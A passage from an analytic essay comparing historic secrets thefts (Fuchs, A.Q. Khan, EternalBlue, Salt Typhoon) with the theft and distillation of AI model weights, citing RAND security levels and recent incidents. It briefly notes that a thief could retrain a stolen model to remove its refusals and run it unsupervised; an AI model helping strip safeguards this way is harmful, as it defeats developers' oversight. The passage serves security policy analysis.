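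Gordon Dean, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. A few months later, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the four spies it knew about had sped it up by at least 18 months. OSTI gives a figure of at least 12 to 18 months, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway believes the secrets saved months or even years (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the time saved, because the Soviet scientists repeated the work.

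The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Dean and the committee had no access to Soviet records. The committee's staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, and they assumed that the Soviet project had gained the same amount of time. Holloway, who interviewed the Soviet scientists and read some of their papers, gives the vaguest estimate.

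There is also a good argument that a shortage of uranium held the Soviet Union back more than a lack of knowledge did. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet test came 50 months later. For most of that time, Kurchatov had a design but no plutonium, because he had too little uranium to build the reactors that make it. In August 1945 his government did not know where it would find more. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, had bought up 97% of the world's known supply, according to *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage and damage to heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did.

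The timetable supports him. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that the find brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year, which is about as much time as all the spies saved, by some estimates. The experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first plutonium-producing one in June 1948, and the bomb test followed 14 months later. Holloway gives an official figure of more than 600,000 people working on the project by 1951, including some 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and only about 100,000 in the laboratories and nuclear plants.

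Espionage helped with production as well as design. The Americans had built three separate plants for enriching uranium, each using a different process, before they learned that gaseous diffusion was the best. Fuchs could tell Moscow which one to choose. But Soviet plants did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951, so this information cannot have sped up the plutonium bomb of 1949. Espionage plausibly saved the Soviets about a year, mostly by helping their scientists avoid mistakes. There is no sign in the Soviet timetable that they would have failed without the spies.

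The theft also harmed American planning. According to a history published by the CIA, its analysts first expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, then moved towards 1953 as they studied the question further. Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer wait. Groves knew more than anyone else about the Soviet penetration of his project, but he seems not to have taken it into account. The United States was planning around a monopoly that it expected to keep for several more years, and investigators identified Fuchs only in the month that the monopoly ended.

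### Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. A centrifuge plant links thousands of these machines, but it uses far less electricity than a gaseous diffusion plant and is easier to hide. Captured German and Austrian engineers developed the centrifuge design in the Soviet Union after the war, and one of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it from memory after he returned to the West in 1956.

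By the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges together through the company URENCO. Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch research firm that subcontracted for URENCO. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, noticed that Khan kept asking for more technical information and saw sensitive material at Khan's home. Veerman reported him, but his warnings were ignored and he lost his job. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority did not recognise what Veerman had done until 2020.

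Khan took home drawings and knowledge of the European companies in the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), in a chronology of his career, considers that knowledge even more important than the drawings. A country that cannot make high-speed bearings can still build a centrifuge if it knows who sells them. In 1976 Pakistan set up an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, later named after Khan, and bought parts through a network of suppliers and front companies. It tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998.

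Long before that test, Khan had begun selling nuclear technology. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that he used the network he had built to supply Pakistan to supply others for profit. Iran appears to have been the first major customer, in 1987. According to the Arms Control Association, Khan helped Iran until at least the mid-1990s and Libya from the early 1990s, possibly into 2002. Libya bought complete centrifuges, parts, blueprints for an advanced model and some low-enriched uranium. Khan also admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, which denies buying any.

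### The BBC China and the warhead drawings

In August 2003 workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The CIA had infiltrated the factory and tracked the shipment to Dubai by satellite, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The smugglers relabelled it "used machinery" there and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Italian authorities seized the parts in October, when the ship docked at Taranto.

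Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme that December and let inspectors in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* recounts that the papers they received included plans for a nuclear warhead, which were in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner, and describes the warhead as Pakistani. But the Arms Control Association cites reports that the drawings had Chinese text and gave step-by-step instructions for a 1960s device, which makes it more likely that China gave the design to Pakistan and Khan passed it on. If so, Libya was at least the third country to hold it.

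In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest. The government maintained that he had acted for personal gain and that his civilian and military superiors had known nothing. It questioned about twenty of his associates, and investigators abroad noted two years later that none had faced prosecution. It refused to let foreign investigators question Khan. He withdrew his confession in 2008 and claimed that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which officials denied.

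Someone in authority very likely knew about the sales, since the goods included whole machines from a laboratory under military guard. That does not prove that the government ordered them, and some officials may have helped while others ignored what was happening. RUSI calls the network a hybrid of state and non-state actors, which is probably as much as the evidence supports. The lesson for any central control regime depends on whether the state was involved. Better supervision might have stopped Khan if he acted alone, but if his superiors approved, Pakistan had itself chosen to spread the technology, and security at Kahuta could not have prevented it.

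The outside world was slow to act despite knowing something of what Khan was doing. Veerman had raised the alarm in the 1970s, and by 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. Yet Libya received the warhead drawings in 2001 or 2002. *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an American diplomat who found it "absolutely shocking" that Khan had spread nuclear knowledge while under watch. The intelligence agencies had a reason to wait, because an early arrest might have left most of the network unknown and in business. But watching a thief to learn more about him also gives him time to make further sales.

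Some of the damage was reversible. Libya, which had little to show for a decade of purchases, surrendered its equipment. Iran kept its programme, and inspectors who saw its centrifuges in 2003 recognised a modified version of the Dutch design. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, although its first weapons used plutonium and owed little to Khan's centrifuges. The theft from a single subcontractor helped four countries to varying degrees, and nobody can be certain there were no other buyers.

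### Whether secrecy kept the number of nuclear states low

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz thought that several countries, including Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina, could build a bomb in about five years if they tried, but none of those three has built one. Holloway regards the international effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as fairly successful. Critics of central control have to explain that record as well as the thefts.

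Secrecy deserves some of the credit. According to Wellerstein, better-informed generals such as Groves would have argued that a government keeps secrets to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, without expecting to prevent it for ever. A secret that lasts ten years may therefore be worth keeping, and the extra expense may persuade some countries not to start. Khan's career supports this view, because Pakistan would have needed years of research to develop the centrifuges he brought home.

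Controlling materials probably did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Libya had centrifuges, a supplier who answered its questions and a warhead design, but it still could not make the fuel for a bomb. Groves's control of uranium also delayed the Soviet Union, though this depended on the common but mistaken belief that uranium was rare. Uranium had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Once the Soviet Union searched in earnest, it found large deposits in East Germany within about a year. Treaties, inspections and alliances also kept many countries from building a bomb, and it is impossible to separate their effect from that of secrecy.

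Publishing the designs would have removed the need to steal them, as a decentralist might point out, but it would also have sped up the spread of the weapon, which is where the harm came from. Defenders would have gained little, because a bomb is no easier to defend against once its design is known, unlike a software flaw, which a hospital can repair once it knows about it. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the more modest proposal of telling Stalin that the bomb existed and seeking joint control of it. Holloway began his research in sympathy with Bohr but changed his mind because he came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

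Khan's theft is also a poor example of what happens when one body holds a secret. Three countries and their subcontractors shared the centrifuge design, and it leaked from FDO, a subcontractor that ignored a warning from its own employee. Fewer firms with better security might have kept the design secret for longer. Spreading it among many holders would have been no safer unless each had been much more careful than FDO.

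### Bomb designs and model weights

The atomic cases are less reassuring about AI than they first appear, because stolen model weights give a thief more than a stolen bomb design does. Most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the uranium or plutonium, as Wellerstein notes, and a country with a stolen blueprint still has to do all of it. Model weights are the finished product of training, which is the expensive part of building an AI model. A thief who copies them needs computers to run the model, but no mines, reactors or large construction workforce. The thief can also make as many more copies as he likes, as if Fuchs had left Los Alamos with plutonium that he could duplicate.

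That shortens the time between a theft and its use. The Soviet Union needed 50 months after receiving a description of the bomb. In that time the United States could in principle have found the leak and prepared, but it didn't find the leak. Someone with stolen weights and enough suitable chips could be running the model within days. If the theft took as long to discover as Fuchs's did, the thief would have used the model for years by then.

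A stolen model is also easier to check than stolen atomic secrets. Soviet physicists spent much effort verifying Fuchs's figures, and his material on the hydrogen bomb misled them. Anyone who has copied a model can test it by asking it questions. The thief also does not need to understand how the model works. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that successful atomic espionage required a trained specialist with critical access and a willingness to betray his country. Greenglass had the access and the willingness, but his lack of training limited what he could deliver. A system administrator could deliver a complete model without knowing anything about machine learning.

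In other respects, weights are less dangerous to lose. They go out of date quickly, whereas Libya was willing to pay for a warhead design that was almost forty years old. A stolen model does not include the skill to train its successor, so a thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal again or learn to train models himself. The need for chips also gives governments something to control after a theft, much as the need for uranium did after 1945. Chip controls work best against someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to automate research, and are weak against a small group that needs only a few copies to plan an attack.

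The difference is greatest in resale. To supply Libya, Khan's network needed a factory in Malaysia, false labels in Dubai and space on a ship, and each gave investigators a chance to find and stop it. A seller of stolen weights could send the same file to ten buyers in an afternoon. Investigators might trace a payment or notice the traffic, but they would have no cargo to seize. A buyer who later agreed to hand over the file, as Gaddafi handed over his centrifuges, could keep a copy.

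## Stolen hacking tools and wiretap systems

Governments have already lost secrets that thieves could copy as easily as a stolen AI model. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2024 US officials announced that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The NSA had not shared its tools, but many companies ran wiretap systems because the law required them to.

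### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft could not repair the flaw as long as the agency kept it secret. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning that the tool had been stolen.

Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), dated 14 March, announced a security update for the flaw that EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool, exploited. The following month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Fortune (2017) still described the group as mysterious a month later. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, locked computers and demanded a ransom. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

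WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), the British National Audit Office's report on the attack on the National Health Service (NHS). MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives a later count of more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

That same evening, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the program from locking more computers by activating a kill switch in its code. He had found the switch by accident, according to the IELR Blog (2017). President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, admitted in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) that "to some degree, we got lucky". Hutchins needed no central authority's permission to act, which supports the decentralist case, but he succeeded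 because the attackers had left a switch that worked on every copy, and defenders cannot plan on that.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The White House described it as a Russian military attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The security firm ESET estimated that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. Three other victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* gives a worldwide total of $10 billion. The NSA leak cannot account for all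 of this damage, because NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue and reach patched computers.

### The hospitals that had not installed the patch

The NHS in England is a fair test of distributed defence because each of its 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, was responsible for its own computer security. WannaCry locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems because no central advice reached them in time, and others relied on records held by an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The National Audit Office reports an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

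All the infected organisations had the same weakness in Windows. Microsoft's patch had been available for two months, and NHS Digital, the service's central technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, which the patch would have protected. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched. One flaw could reach all the trusts because they used the same product, even though each made its own decisions about it.

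Carelessness explains only part of the delay in installing updates. A hospital cannot update the software in an MRI scanner if only the manufacturer is able to do it. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published just after the attack, concedes that updating is a formidable practical challenge for many customers. Installing every update immediately is also risky. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed many of its customers' computers.

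The central bodies lacked the power to make up for the trusts' neglect. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it could not order any to improve. The health department had no formal way to check which trusts had followed the alerts. The national systems that NHS Digital ran, including the NHS email service, were not infected. This supports giving a central body the power to enforce basic security, which is a much smaller power than deciding who may hold a capability.

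The other 202 trusts were not locked out, and 20 of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals kept treating emergency patients all weekend. Timing partly explains why this looks like the local failure that decentralists predict. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes were hit early in the day, before Hutchins found the switch. Without him, the number of infected trusts would probably have been much higher.

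WannaCry hit hospitals because the NSA had failed to keep EternalBlue safe and the hospitals had not installed the patch. Without the stolen tool, the attackers would have had to find or buy another way in. The patch would have made the tool useless against the hospitals.

### Why governments keep flaws secret

Microsoft blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws and wanted a rule requiring them to report flaws to the manufacturer. Its president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the danger in one way, because thieves can copy EternalBlue without limit but can fire a missile only once. It overstates the danger in another, because a patch protects every computer that has it from all copies of EternalBlue, and no similar defense exists against missiles.

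Intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret so they can use them to spy on people they could not otherwise reach. Bossert said at the White House briefing that using the flaws also sometimes lets agencies discover who is behind an attack, or find that someone has broken into a company and warn it.

The United States decides which software flaws to keep secret through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments weigh what the agencies would gain by keeping a flaw secret against how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The government published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Bossert said the government disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept about 10%. He said the NSA was not at all to blame for WannaCry,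 because North Korea had turned the Windows flaw into a weapon and used it. When a reporter asked whether that flaw had been among the 10%, he said only that it predated the administration.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it gives every flaw equal weight, and nine flaws in obscure products may matter less than one in Windows. Reviewers also need to consider how well the agency can guard the flaws it keeps, since a flaw that outsiders would not have found for ten years can be stolen much sooner.

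A better defence of the NSA is that disclosure does not help people who ignore patches. Many of the machines that WannaCry infected had gone two months without the available patch, and some would have gone years. But if the agency had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, owners would have had years to install the patch, and newer computers would have come with it already installed. If the Post's account is right, the NSA's warning to Microsoft still did a great deal of good, because without it the Shadow Brokers would probably have published a tool that worked on almost every Windows computer. Companies now make similar choices when they restrict AI models that can find software flaws.

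### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that they can intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. Because they handle these orders, the companies also have information about whom the authorities are watching. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents are under suspicion.

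Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the group had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. They said it had also accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* adds that the group compromised systems used for wiretap requests. The agencies did not claim that the group had used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls.

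The known extent of the campaign has since grown. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine American companies as victims, including Verizon and AT&T, and says the group targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was a presidential candidate. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that the FBI has found victims in more than 80 countries and that the group stayed in state National Guard networks for almost a year.

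The intruders got in through flaws in ordinary network equipment, including Cisco routers, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. In August 2026, a House committee suggested that leftover connections to three Chinese state carriers may have helped them. The Federal Communications Commission had barred the carriers from American networks but never made them remove their equipment from other companies' data centres. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests the carrier may have been involved, but traffic can cross a network without its owner taking part in an attack.

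A report CISA commissioned, dated June 2022, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks, and the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued in a statement quoted by Gallagher that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the intrusions. He may be too confident, because one weakness in the report was an old signalling system that phone networks use to exchange information, and two former officials said the intruders did not get in that way. Still, CISA's secrecy made it harder for anyone outside government to press the companies for repairs.

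On 17 February 2026, the FBI noticed unusual activity on one of its own systems, which stores records of whom the targets of investigations call and contact online, but not what they say. The intruders came in through an outside supplier, according to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026), and the bureau classed the breach as a major incident. Unnamed officials suspect China, but the FBI has not said so publicly. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues were told that the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants, and they could not establish a link to Salt Typhoon (*FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, 2026).

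### The warning in "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen other security specialists, warned that thieves could also use access built for the authorities. The paper was a response to American and British officials who wanted a way to read encrypted messages with a warrant. It argued that companies would have to keep keys they should normally delete, and that whoever stored those keys would become a target. Adding this access would also make systems more complicated, which usually creates more flaws. The paper cited a case in Greece, where intruders switched on the interception functions in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

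Greece is better evidence for the warning than Salt Typhoon, because the Greek intruders used the interception functions themselves. The Salt Typhoon intruders entered through routers, and the call records they took are ones that telephone companies would keep for billing even without a wiretap law. Because of the law, the companies also held information about surveillance requests, and the intruders stole some of it. Salt Typhoon is therefore evidence that wiretap systems attract thieves, but not that they let thieves in.

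Police and intelligence agencies have a serious case for keeping wiretap systems, because a wiretap may be the only way to follow a kidnapper or a spy, and a court has to approve it. The alternative is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. This protects conversations even when the telephone company has been careless, but it also prevents police with a warrant from reading messages in transit. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians, the people most likely to be targets, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, evidently because it thought the protection was worth the loss of access.

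### Likelihood, spread and recovery

Neither case gives a yearly rate of theft. The NSA does not publish how many flaws it holds or has lost. For the telephone companies, the count is nine. Each company has different customers, so every further break-in exposes more people, unlike repeated thefts from laboratories that all hold the same secret. Flaws in widely used routers make it likely that intruders will get into several companies in the same campaign.

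As far as anyone knows, EternalBlue spread much further than the wiretap information has. Two hostile governments used the tool within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers publishing it, and their victims included companies and hospitals with no connection to the NSA. Salt Typhoon also has many victims, but a spy service has good reason to keep what it steals to itself. Secrecy also delays discovery. Salt Typhoon's intruders were inside some networks for many months before anyone noticed, whereas WannaCry appeared on victims' screens within hours.

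Most victims of the 2017 attacks recovered. NHS England closed its emergency response a week after WannaCry struck. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group hit by NotPetya, lost its most important medical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the Department of Justice. Anyone who installed the patch was safe from EternalBlue, even though copies of the tool still circulate.

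Telephone companies can also repair their networks, and CISA (2024) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance for doing so in December 2024. But repairs cannot recover the stolen call records or erase what China learned about whom the FBI was watching. The theft of model weights would also be irreversible, because nobody can patch a copy on someone else's computer. Defenders could still repair the software flaws that a stolen model found, but they would have to install the patches faster than the hospitals did.

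## The theft of model weights from AI companies

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026. Most recorded incidents are of other kinds. People with permission to use a model have leaked it, and a Google engineer took documents about the machines that train models. US agencies also accuse Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by sending those models millions of questions. Security specialists most fear that a state will quietly copy a company's best model.

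### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs computers and a description of the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or less than $7 per million words. A thief with a few rented machines would probably pay more than a company with thousands of busy chips, but still far less than the cost of training.

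A thief can also run the model without the developer's supervision and retrain it to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse. Even a court order or a ransom payment cannot guarantee that every copy has been deleted.

Frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company has a chance of noticing a transfer that large. This doesn't help protect the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember.

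The most valuable models may be ones the public never sees. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Someone who stole such a model could use its abilities before most defenders had been able to test their own systems with it.

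### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including exploited software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins, and found real examples of most. They estimated how feasible each kind would be for five classes of attacker, and described a security level (SL) to match each class.

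| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

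A company at SL4 should withstand the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year. It might still lose its weights if that state made stealing them a top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developing it might take five years and help from national security agencies. It is also difficult to isolate a model that customers have to reach over the internet.

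RAND asks for two independent security layers at security level 3 (SL3), four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The layers' independence matters more than their number, because a weakness common to all the layers can defeat eight about as easily as four.

Each extra layer of security also protects against only some kinds of attack. Good network security does not stop a bribed employee, and RAND warns that effort spent defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

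The specialists agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about attackers whose most advanced operations remain secret.

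### How secure the laboratories are now

AI companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. The Substack article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, however, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states. If that is right, most have not reached SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates.

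*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic has claimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by organised criminals and corporate spies, who are SL3 attackers on RAND's scale of security levels. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". The third version of its safety policy requires protection against insiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

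METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists protection of weights as a common element. These policies describe what companies intend to do, and outsiders would need a realistic trial attack to learn whether the companies have done it. None of the estimates above puts the industry's security at a level that would stop even a state's routine operations.

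Competition is one reason the companies have not gone further. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, their security teams want better protection but try to avoid slowing development. The paper also describes the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would be pressuring it to move quickly. This supports a security rule that binds every frontier laboratory, which only a government or an agreement among all of them could provide.

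### Leaks, break-ins and the Ding case

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both models were far weaker than today's, so the leaks are weak evidence of how much harm a leak could do now.

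A contractor was also the weak point in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this happened on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to selected organisations. Such access is much less serious than obtaining the model's weights, because the developer can cut it off. But Meta, Mistral and Anthropic all lost control through outsiders they trusted, as the centrifuge developers did through the Dutch firm FDO, and the three AI companies' own servers may have been secure at the time.

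Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, committed the most thoroughly documented theft by an AI company's employee. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The documents could help a rival build a training system, but they included no model weights, so the rival would still have to train a model.

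This kind of know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useful technique may exist in code, messages and people's memories at once, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass it on. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology. The paper recommends compartmentation, which the Army used in the Manhattan Project. To keep out the most capable states, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Researchers used to talking freely would probably get less done under these restrictions.

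### What the companies have told Congress

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a hostile group with the weights of an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that a Chinese theft could instantly eliminate America's lead.

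According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), senators had already sent similar questions to nine companies in April and asked for answers by 20 May. They wanted to know how the companies vetted staff with privileged access and how many of those staff were Chinese nationals. Ding is a Chinese national, so the second question is relevant. But a company that judged its staff mainly by nationality would have trusted Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both Americans.

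Even complete answers would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. The small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have taken place. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, classes the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would stop companies from hiding thefts they knew about, but it would not uncover the ones they had missed.

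### Distillation

Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, in which a company collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers often use distillation to make smaller models, but American laboratories forbid customers from using it to build a rival. Anthropic has described distillation that involved about 28.8 million queries sent through nearly 25,000 accounts. That is an average of about 1,150 queries per account, which a busy programmer might also send, so a single account might not look suspicious.

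In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

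The agencies also reject DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 for $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek gained by distillation. Buterin used roughly the same figure to argue against licensing thresholds. If the agencies are right, the figure is better evidence of how cheaply a company can follow by copying a more expensive model than of what it costs to lead. Either way, a threshold based on training cost would miss the follower's model.

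Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, in which case only the dates are wrong. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so anyone could use it without deceiving OpenAI. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory unreliable evidence of how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

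Beijing has rejected such accusations before. In April 2025 a House committee claimed that DeepSeek staff had infiltrated American models, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called its claims "groundless" (The Washington Times, 2025). In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The evidence that the queries took place is stronger than the evidence for that conclusion. A laboratory can count the requests on its own servers, but it cannot see how much they contributed to a rival's training. It would also benefit from restrictions on cheaper competitors.

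Distillation differs from weight theft in two ways that help defenders. The copy has only some of the original's ability, and the requests pass through the developer's servers, where staff can look for them during the copying. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and, for suspected copiers, subtly altered answers. Help Net Security adds that a company could quietly switch suspects to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why, which could matter a good deal to a hospital or a security team.

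Because the copiers spread their requests over many companies and cloud services, no single provider sees the whole campaign. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about it. It also describes a bill that would have the US government identify the copiers and consider sanctions against them. Neither measure requires a central body to decide who may build a model.

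### Whether a few laboratories can be guarded

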